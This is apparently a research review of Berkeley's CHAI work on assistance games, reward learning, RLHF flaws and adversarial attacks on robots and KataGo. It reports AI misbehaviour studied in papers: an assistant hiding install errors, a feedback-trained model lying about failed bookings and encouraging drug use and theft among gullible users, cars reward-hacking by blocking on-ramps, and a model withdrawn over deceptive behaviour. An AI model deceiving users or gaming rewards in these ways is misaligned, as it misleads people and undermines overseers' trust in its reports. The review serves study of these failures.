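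Extra help with training raised the assistant's share to only 7%. Part of that help was rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules, including what each move leads to and who has won. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which house is worth points. AssistanceZero therefore trains its network to make four predictions from the history of the game:

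- which actions look promising
- how many points will follow
- which block the finished house has at each location
- what the person will do next.

The last two predictions take the place of the missing rules. To evaluate an action, the program draws a likely human response, works out the resulting state, and scores the step by averaging over its predictions of the house. It then continues searching from that state. The network trains on the search results, the true house and what the simulated person actually did.

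Predicting the house block by block makes the problem manageable because the assistant needs 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, rather than one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These probabilities are enough to score a step because the game awards points one block at a time.

With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. Together they finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the simulated person alone. AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off its search after training and let the network choose actions by itself, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play. A version with no memory of earlier steps did not help the person.

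### Which simulated person?

The researchers recorded five people building 18 houses, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping. They compared eight models of a human builder. Two models tried to score as many points as possible and predicted human actions badly. After ten minutes, they had completed at least 99% of the house on average, compared with 80% for real people. Models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the best of them had finished only 41%. A hybrid that searches for good actions while staying close to what an imitation model would do reached 75%, and the researchers chose it for the main experiments.

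The assistants trained with the two point-scoring models did worst with other partners. One of those models approximated Boltzmann rationality, the same assumption Malik and colleagues had used to make their simulated people more realistic, but it wasn't realistic enough in this game.

The main comparison was with two simpler kinds of assistant. One learned to predict a builder's next action and acted only when confident, much as coding tools complete a line. The other started from the same network and learned to imitate the experienced human helper. Each worked with the hybrid model on 1,000 test houses.

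| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study, sixteen people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, with no assistant, the imitation assistant, AssistanceZero and an expert human. Nobody told them which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when they corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it would remove several similar ones.

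### How far the result goes

AssistanceZero is the best evidence that assistance games can work in practice. The gain was large and carried over to real people who were new to the system, and the assistant learned from corrections without anyone programming it to. The center also has a good claim to the credit, since Russell and Dragan are co-authors, all eight authors were at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy's funding for the center helped pay for the work.

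The comparison with current industrial methods is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they didn't test RLHF. They argue that it doesn't suit the game because people would have to judge single moves, more than half of which are just steps in some direction. Their imitation assistant stands in for an earlier stage of chatbot training, and it learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human helper. AssistanceZero also depended on recordings, since the researchers used all 18 to build its simulated partner, but it could then play any number of new practice games with that partner. Although this is an advantage of the method, the imitation assistant is still a poor substitute for a commercial system trained on vast amounts of data.

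The experiment also did not test the hardest objections to the theory. The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the assistant's prior about what people want was roughly right from the start. The goal was an exact plan, and the computer could check every block against it. The experiment therefore did not address Carey and Neth's worry about machines whose prior or reward model is wrong, and nobody tried to switch the assistant off.

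AssistanceZero also solves a reduced version of the game. It fixes a model of the person and finds the assistant's best response, so it never computes how the person should teach. This seems sensible given the Overcooked results, but it abandons the feature that set the original theory apart, which was solving for the person's and the assistant's strategies together.

### From blocks to conversations

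Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method could train a language model. Each message is a move in the game, and the hidden goal is a written description of a task. One language model plays the user, and another reads the description and decides whether the assistant completed the task. For a coding assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests. Hiding some of the tests from the user would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed.

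The researchers expect such an assistant to ask more questions than one trained with RLHF, and to have less reason to deceive, since fooling the simulated user would not increase its reward. It could still try to fool the judge, though they think this is less likely because the judge would know the task and be as capable as the assistant. Minecraft did not have this risk, because the computer had the actual plan and the assistant could not mislead it.

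Other researchers now train language models with simulated users, and what the models learn depends heavily on how those users behave. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent earned reward for drawing out a simulated user's hidden goal. In early experiments, it learned to ask repeatedly whether the user had anything to add, because the overly cooperative user responded by revealing the next part of the goal. The researchers had to train the agent with a stricter user.

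The original assistance game has no separate reward for gathering information, but leaving that reward out would not have fixed the problem, because vague questions really were a good strategy with that user.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a different difficulty in training agents that use software tools. The researchers deleted part of the simulated user's reply before it reached the agent. The trained agent already asked for most of the missing identifiers, and pushing it to ask more questions recovered little. It still had trouble recognizing, before acting, which requirement was unresolved. Unlike the machine in an assistance game, a language model doesn't start with a complete list of possible goals and a probability for each, which it could use to identify what it is still uncertain about.

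In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), every assistant trained over whole conversations with a simulated user did better than the small model it started from, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The reward came from either a separate judge or the simulated user.

These projects share several elements with the method in *AssistanceZero*, but the overlap is weak evidence that the center influenced them. Simulated customers were already common in tests of dialogue systems and tool-using agents, and researchers could easily have developed the same setup from those tests.

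### Helping without knowing the goal

Dragan and others at Berkeley and Princeton took another route, which avoids inferring the goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses a common annoyance with coding assistants, which is that they write a long block of code, guess wrong somewhere in the middle, and leave the user to repair it. Its method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the user has a real choice to make.

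The training data is ordinary code that people have written. From a random point in a program, a language model estimates how likely the following text is, and the method keeps the longest stretch that is still predictable enough:

i* = the largest i for which −log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η.

Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models work with, and η is a threshold the researchers choose. If η is 3, for example, the stretch ends before its total probability falls to one in eight. The assistant then learns to produce only that stretch, without anyone having to rate its suggestions.

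In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred Empower to a strong baseline. Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, but the programmers accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. When a language model played the programmer, Empower on average nearly tripled the success rate on difficult coding problems compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of an assistance game in which the user's power to affect the outcome stands in for the user's unknown reward. This fixed proxy is probably safer than most, since it favors leaving decisions to people. Empower shares the aim of assistance games, but its assistant neither holds nor updates beliefs about what the user wants, so the off-switch argument gives it no reason to accept correction.

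### Knowing when to hand over

Another project studies when a machine should let someone else take over. CHAI's *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025) announced a benchmark by Khanh Nguyen, Benjamin Plaut, Tu Trinh and Mohamad Danesh for a problem they call "learning to yield and request control". A weak agent, the novice, faces an unfamiliar task. At each step it either acts or lets an expert act, but the expert's help carries a penalty.

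In the version that *YRC-Bench* tests, the novice can't practice with the expert beforehand, so it has to judge from its own experience when it needs help. The experts are simulated. To estimate the best achievable score, the researchers trained PPO on the test tasks with the expert present, which the methods being tested can't do. Duo-AI, the project's software documentation, explains that people would make a poor standard here because situations that are hard for a machine may look easy to a person, or vice versa. Even this simple setting remains an open challenge, according to Duo-AI's *Problem setting*.

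This is useful safety research, but it deals with a different kind of uncertainty from the off-switch game. The machine in that game defers because the person knows what is worth doing, while the novice in the benchmark defers because the expert is better at the task. A machine could become excellent at handing over control when driving gets difficult and still have no reason to let a person change the destination.

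### Have the labs adopted it?

No frontier lab is publicly known to have trained a deployed model by solving an assistance game, though labs keep many training details private, so one may have tried. In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues still called assistance games a poorly studied way to train assistants, and they left a version for language models to future work.

The method has also spread little among academics. Shallow Review's map of AI safety research lists five papers under *Assistance games, assistive agents*, and Russell or Dragan co-wrote four of them.

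Under a broad enough definition, every lab uses assistance games. Ellis and colleagues count learning from human preferences as a special case, in which the person's actions serve only to inform the machine about the reward, and RLHF would then qualify. But a chatbot trained this way doesn't have to keep track of what it still doesn't know about the user's goal, and that uncertainty was the center's whole argument for why a machine would accept correction. Labs may well have picked up looser ideas from the center, such as that an assistant should ask before acting on a vague request, though they could also have learned that from users' complaints.

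Russell still thinks the labs are taking the wrong approach. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he calls it a "fundamental mistake" to train machines in a way that makes them pursue human goals for themselves. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade someone to marry it, a normal human goal that is bizarre in a machine. He proposes assistance games as the alternative.

In October 2026 Russell gave an interview that The Information published as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI had just scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed deceptive behavior, and Russell's reaction was "I think it's about time". A Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), reports that he regrets introducing the term "alignment" in 2014 because it leads people to think the only solution is a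 machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it running.

This is consistent with what Russell has argued since 2016. Assistance games start from the premise that the machine doesn't know the objective, so giving up on perfect alignment doesn't require abandoning them. But InternetUA's account doesn't mention assistance games. In it, Russell proposes that governments require developers to have their models certified before release, as they do for passenger aircraft.

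## Reward-learning research and its influence on how labs train models

Labs train chatbots on rewards learned from people, though they may not solve assistance games. The center has studied reward learning since it opened. Its researchers produced several new methods and some of the most useful criticism of RLHF, which some people wrongly credit them with inventing.

### A written reward as evidence

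Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues asked what a robot should do in a situation its designer never considered. In their example, Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect the robot to encounter lava, so her reward function ignores it. If the robot later encounters lava and optimizes the reward function as written, it may drive straight through.

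Their robot treats Alice's reward as a clue to what she wants. It assumes that she tends to write proxies that work well in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of a robot that follows the proxy in training).

Here β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true reward. Let w be a candidate list of weights for features such as grass and lava, and let φ̃ be the average amount of each feature that a robot following Alice's proxy would meet in training. Then

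P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy Alice could have written.

The lava example follows from this formula. In a place without lava, no proxy could lead a robot over lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every proxy and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot learns something about grass from Alice's choice, but it remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

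A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still enter the lava if it maximizes its average estimate, because this method does not account for how uncertain the estimate is. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore had the robot sample possible reward weights and plan for the worst of them. On simulated maps with 5% lava, after training maps with none, it entered lava much less often than a robot that took the proxy literally. It also did well with 50 raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that labeled every patch as dirt, grass or target, because it had to infer what she wanted from behavior planned on those labels, which have no simple relation to the raw readings.

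A robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought it should ask the designer instead. Their method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, so Carey's objection to the off-switch result applies here too. The experiments used a simulated designer and tiny maps.

Two follow-ups appeared within a year. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate proxy for each environment, then combines the proxies into one estimate of the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to be more complicated than any proxy the designer could have written. The center has a strong claim to the original work, since all five authors were at Berkeley and thanked the center for its support.

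### One model for many kinds of feedback

If a written reward is evidence, so are many other things people do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, described one way to interpret them all. The robot asks which options the person had and which robot behavior each option stands for. It then assumes that the person probably chose a good one:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c))),

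where c is the person's choice, ψ(c) is the behavior it stands for and r is the reward. This is the Boltzmann model again, with β measuring how reliably people choose well.

| What the person does | What else they could have done | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two behaviors | Pick the other | The behavior they picked |
| Demonstrates a task | Do it any other way | The demonstration |
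| Pushes a robot arm aside | Push it differently | The arm's planned path, bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | Everything the robot had done so far, then nothing |
| Writes a reward function | Write another | The behavior that reward would produce |

Suppose a robot is about to drive over a rug, stopping is worth 2 more to its owner than continuing, and β is 1. Under the model, there is an 88% chance that the owner switches the robot off. If that happens, the robot can infer that crossing the rug was probably a bad idea and avoid it next time. It would lose this information if it treated the off switch only as a way to stop. Jeon and his co-authors also count shoes lined up by a door as evidence, since somebody must have taken the trouble to arrange them.

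The weak point is the list of options the person could have chosen from. In a comparison, the robot is given both options, but in a demonstration it has to infer what else the person could have done, and a wrong inference can lead it to the wrong reward. The paper mostly organizes methods that others had already invented, although it also helps researchers combine them.

### Measuring a reward function without training on it

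Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward function by training a system on it and watching what the system does, which is slow and can mislead them. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The system chooses A, so the error goes unnoticed. If A later becomes unavailable, the system chooses C, the option the user likes least.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to compare reward functions directly, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Such comparisons are difficult because two reward functions can look quite different and still make the same behavior optimal. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behavior is best. Russell and two co-authors proved in 1999 that potential shaping doesn't either. It adds a bonus when the agent reaches a promising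 state and subtracts it when the agent leaves.

EPIC first removes any shaping by converting each reward function R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. A shaping bonus attached to any state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

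Gleave and his co-authors tested EPIC in a simulated maze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in one maze and then moved the wall. A return closer to zero is better.

| Reward function | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Under 0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical scores | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
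| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The inverse reinforcement learning methods each train an agent alongside the reward. Those agents scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, which made the rewards look good. But new agents trained from scratch on the same rewards did very badly, as EPIC had predicted.

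EPIC can also give misleading results. The researchers designed a reward with a false goal on the far side of the wall. When they measured distance using random moves, which rarely got that far, EPIC placed this reward 0.017 from the true one, closer than any of the learned rewards. But agents trained on it scored about −30. Adding expert moves to the random ones raised the distance to 0.397.

They also proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong reward, even in a new environment. But the bound is multiplied by 16K/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and K is at least 1 and grows when the moves used to compute the distance leave out ones that matter. If γ is 0.99, the multiplier is at least 1,600. The bound is then so loose that the maze results are more persuasive than the proof.

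Other researchers have used and analyzed EPIC. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used it to check rewards from a model trained on images and text. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) built it into a training method, and *STARC* (2023) analyzed it within a general framework for distances between reward functions. A company training a chatbot would find EPIC harder to use because it has no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues acknowledged that researchers rarely have one outside benchmarks.

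### What feedback can never reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain indistinguishable however much feedback people give, so more data doesn't always fix a learned reward.

If a drive reaches the office 90% of the time and ends in a crash 10% of the time, someone's decision to drive can reveal at most the average value of the trip. An average of 4 fits a sensible reward function that values arriving at 10 and crashing at −50, but it also fits an absurd one that values arriving at 0 and crashing at +40. On an icy day, when half of all trips end in a crash, the sensible function values the drive at −20 and the absurd one values it at +20.

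Skalse and his co-authors proved a general version of this. Wherever the odds of an action's outcomes differ between training and the new environment, demonstrations place essentially no limit on which actions score best under the learned reward. The result assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself.

Comparisons can reveal more, because people can directly compare a safe trip with a crash. If people make mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts, unlimited comparisons of short stretches of behavior determine the reward for every step possible in that environment.

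Raters who never made mistakes would reveal less about their preferences than raters who sometimes do. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10. A perfect rater's choices reveal only the ranking, which isn't enough to tell whether a guaranteed 1 is better than a coin flip between 0 and 10. With β at 1, a rater who sometimes errs picks 1 over 0 about 73% of the time and 10 over 1 about 99.99% of the time, so the error rates show how far apart the values are. In practice, this way of learning is fragile because it depends on people making mistakes in just the right pattern, and Skalse and colleagues doubted that they do.

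Russell listed the paper among the center's publications in his 2023 report, but he was the only author affiliated with the center. The two lead authors were at Oxford and Melbourne.

### When raters disagree

The comparison model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what RLHF learns when people want different things. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they were following.

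They give the example of a college-advice chatbot. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it adds 1.2 points per user on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

With more than two answers, the result isn't simple majority rule either. Siththaranjan and his co-authors proved that, if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the standard method ranks answers by how often each one beats the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Imagine that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

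- A beats B and C 60% of the time each, an average of 60%.
- B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%.
- C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, an average of 20%.

B wins, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. If C were not among the answers, A would win. The majority could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40% and leave A ahead with 60%. So raters who understand the system have a reason to misreport their preferences.

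Siththaranjan and his co-authors proposed learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed. They trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labels showing which were which. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. Their best version, which used the bottom of each answer's range as its score, did so in 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

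The improvement came from the cautious scoring. When the same model used its average score, it scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model did. The researchers tested only reward models, so they didn't show that a chatbot trained this way would resist jailbreaks.

A company that knows which comparisons are about safety can more simply train two reward models. Meta had already done this for its Llama 2 models, released five months before the paper. The new method is more useful when nobody recorded why raters disagreed.

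The Borda result has become a standard reference in research on AI and voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats it as central to understanding how RLHF combines people's preferences, but also notes a limit to the comparison with elections. An election has a short list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce practically endless answers, and the answers people see change as training continues.

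### When raters can't see everything

Raters may also judge work they can't fully see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so if the log is clean, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped an optional package or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

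Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping the package 0. Someone who sees a clean log and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values it at −0.6, so hiding the error looks much better to them than showing it, although it is actually worse. If they thought the chance was 90%, they would value the clean log at −5.4, and hiding the error would look worse than showing it.

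Evaluators who are too suspicious cause a different problem. If they mistake an assistant's quiet successes for failures, it learns to print long logs that nobody wants to read, to prove that it did the work. Lang and his colleagues call this "overjustification". They use "deceptive inflation" for behavior that makes people overestimate the assistant's performance more. They proved that whenever evaluators see only part of what happens and RLHF selects a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of the two.

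The proof starts from the fact that the gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals people's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. The policy RLHF prefers looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its gap must be larger, which means that people on average overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The theorem is useful mainly for identifying these two ways RLHF can go wrong. It doesn't show how often they happen, and "deceptive" here doesn't imply that the system intends to deceive anyone.

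One remedy is to build what the person can and can't see into the learning algorithm. In four small test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, and the corrected version found it in three. But the correction requires knowing what people believe about the things they can't see, and nobody has that information for a real chatbot's users. Even knowing those beliefs perfectly isn't always enough, because if a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, no amount of feedback on logs can show that people dislike the hiding.

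Five of the six authors, including Russell and Dragan, were at Berkeley. The theory also covers direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF that has no separate reward model, because both methods learn from the same judgments.

### When users can be manipulated

Companies can also train models on ratings from their users, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how this might change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, and the researchers then trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

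The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. The model learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rated encouragement highly.

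Even when only 2% of the users in the personal-problem conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else. The background descriptions of the users who rewarded it hinted that they were gullible, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed the hint. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

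Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the personal-problem conversations, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of them, which is harder to detect.

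Williams and his co-authors chose settings in which harmful behavior earned good ratings, so the experiment shows that training leads models to exploit such opportunities when they exist, but not how common they are. No real people took part, partly for ethical reasons. Paid raters may be harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. But the paper cites a separate study from the same year in which RLHF taught models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions.

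OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery. The paper had described the danger about five months earlier, but there is no sign that it influenced the update or the withdrawal.

### When a good proxy stops working

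All of these problems can produce a reward model that seems fine until a system optimizes it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a definition of this failure, known as reward hacking. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary pattern of behavior, called the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

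Their clearest example is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when they rewarded the self-driving cars for average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. This kept highway traffic flowing freely but left the drivers on the ramps stuck there, unable to get to work.

The definition leads to a guarantee. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

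true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Here χ² measures how far the system has moved from the base policy, in both its actions and the situations it reaches. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

RLHF penalizes a chatbot for moving too far from its original behavior, usually with a measure called KL divergence. Laidlaw and his co-authors recommend χ² divergence instead because it penalizes very unusual behavior much more heavily. They tested both in a simulation of insulin dosing where the proxy reward gave too much weight to cost. The base policy scored −72.6, and a system trained with no penalty scored −599. With the usual RLHF-style penalty, the score was −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy's, while with the χ² penalty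 it was −47.6.

The gain for chatbots was small. The usual penalty raised the score from 16.37 to 16.81 and χ² raised it to 16.94, but the gap between the two was smaller than the variation between training runs with the usual penalty. The "true" reward in that test was only a larger reward model. For a chatbot giving a single answer, penalizing situations as well as actions makes no difference, so the method has more potential for agents that take many steps. Labs now train many such agents, and Laidlaw and colleagues had this use in mind.

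### Did RLHF come from the center?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* introduced the version of RLHF that today's methods descend from. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, published it in June 2017, ten months after the center's launch. People compared pairs of short video clips, and about 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

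None of the six authors was on the center's faculty. Abbeel was at OpenAI at the time and may well have discussed the work with them, but he isn't an author.

Learning from comparisons was already established. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had published a method in 2011, and Christiano and his co-authors wrote in their 2017 paper that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's later work. Jeon and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with introducing deep neural networks as reward functions in this line of research. In July 2017, Dragan, Sadigh and two Berkeley colleagues published a way to choose the most informative comparisons, too late for Christiano's paper to draw on it.

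Christiano and his co-authors cited the center's founding theory, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. They noted that one could see their method as an instance of it in which the person can only state preferences, but they didn't take their algorithm from the theory.

Similar remarks may explain some of the confusion about where RLHF came from. Lang and colleagues call it a special case of reward-rational choice and say it can also be seen as a special case of assistance. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a general theory can include a method that someone else invented, and reward-rational choice was published almost three years after RLHF.

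RLHF and the center's research both have roots in inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998. He and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000, and Christiano and his co-authors cited that work as an existing way to learn a reward when people can demonstrate the task. Russell therefore deserves some credit for the general idea of learning a reward and then optimizing it, but the center doesn't, because it didn't open until 2016.

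After 2017 the main steps towards chatbots took place inside the labs. OpenAI researchers applied RLHF to language models in 2019 and to summarizing text in 2020. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's immediate predecessor, says its method follows those two projects. Leike and Christiano co-wrote that paper, and Amodei and Brown co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant.

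The center's own researchers give much the same history. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite the OpenAI and Anthropic papers for the use of RLHF in language models, and Laidlaw and his co-authors trace RLHF's standard penalty to OpenAI's summarization work. Russell didn't list RLHF among the center's research areas in his 2023 report, published six months after ChatGPT made the method famous.

### Have labs used the center's later work?

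No frontier lab has publicly reported training a deployed model with inverse reward design, distributional preference learning or the χ² penalty, and no lab training paper or system card from 2025 or 2026 is known to credit any of them. Labs publish much less about training than they once did, so this is only weak evidence that no lab uses these methods.

The best-documented link is the EPIC paper, which Gleave, Dennis and Russell wrote with Legg and Leike, who had both co-written the 2017 paper. Gleave was at both Berkeley and DeepMind, and Leike did part of the work at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI. So people who had helped create RLHF knew the center's work and thought it worth their time. In this case, though, the labs' method came first, and the center's researchers helped find ways to check it.

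The studies of RLHF's flaws could have influenced the labs without being cited. A researcher who has read about hidden error messages may design a better test for a coding agent and never mention the paper. But labs also see these failures in their own products, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and have strong commercial reasons to fix them. The center's influence on academics is easier to trace because they cite what they use. Its contribution there has been mostly to the analysis of reward learning.

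## Robustness, benchmarks and other work the center counts as its own

Some of the best-known papers in the center's reports lie outside its stated agenda, including ones that present a way to beat superhuman Go programs, an exam for language models and a theorem about why machines might seek power. The center supervised some of this work from start to finish. Its only link to other papers is that it lists some of their authors as members.

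### Winning by falling over

Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a neural network misread it. But a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by moving around in front of it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether movement alone could defeat a trained robot.

The researchers used simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers stopped the runner from learning any further and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for winning. This took about eight hours on four processor cores and less than 3% as many steps as the runner's own training.

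The original blocker won 47% of games, and the new one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, even though hiding the original blocker's position made the runner do worse. So the new blocker won because of what the runner saw. Odd behavior alone wasn't enough, since a blocker that stayed limp won less than 1% of games.

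The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo, where falling over loses the match, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of matches, one opponent fell over trying to tackle it, but the attacker did worse than a normal wrestler against two others. The attack did badly with four-legged robots, perhaps because fewer of the victim's inputs describe the attacker's body.

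Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a second blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had originally. But the second blocker had to trip the runner to win, which is a more ordinary tactic, so the retraining had partly fixed the problem.

This paper is as much the center's work as any of its papers on assistance games. All six authors were at Berkeley, including Russell and the center's research engineer Cody Wild, and the code is on the center's GitHub account.

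### Beating superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not especially good at their games, so stronger systems might not share their weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo learned by playing itself, and before each move it searches through possible continuations.

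The researchers trained an attacker on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the attacker planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to run KataGo on any position, but not access to its internal settings.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

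They trained again with the rule in place and got a much more serious attack. The new attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. Amateurs beat the attacker, but it won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a search setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

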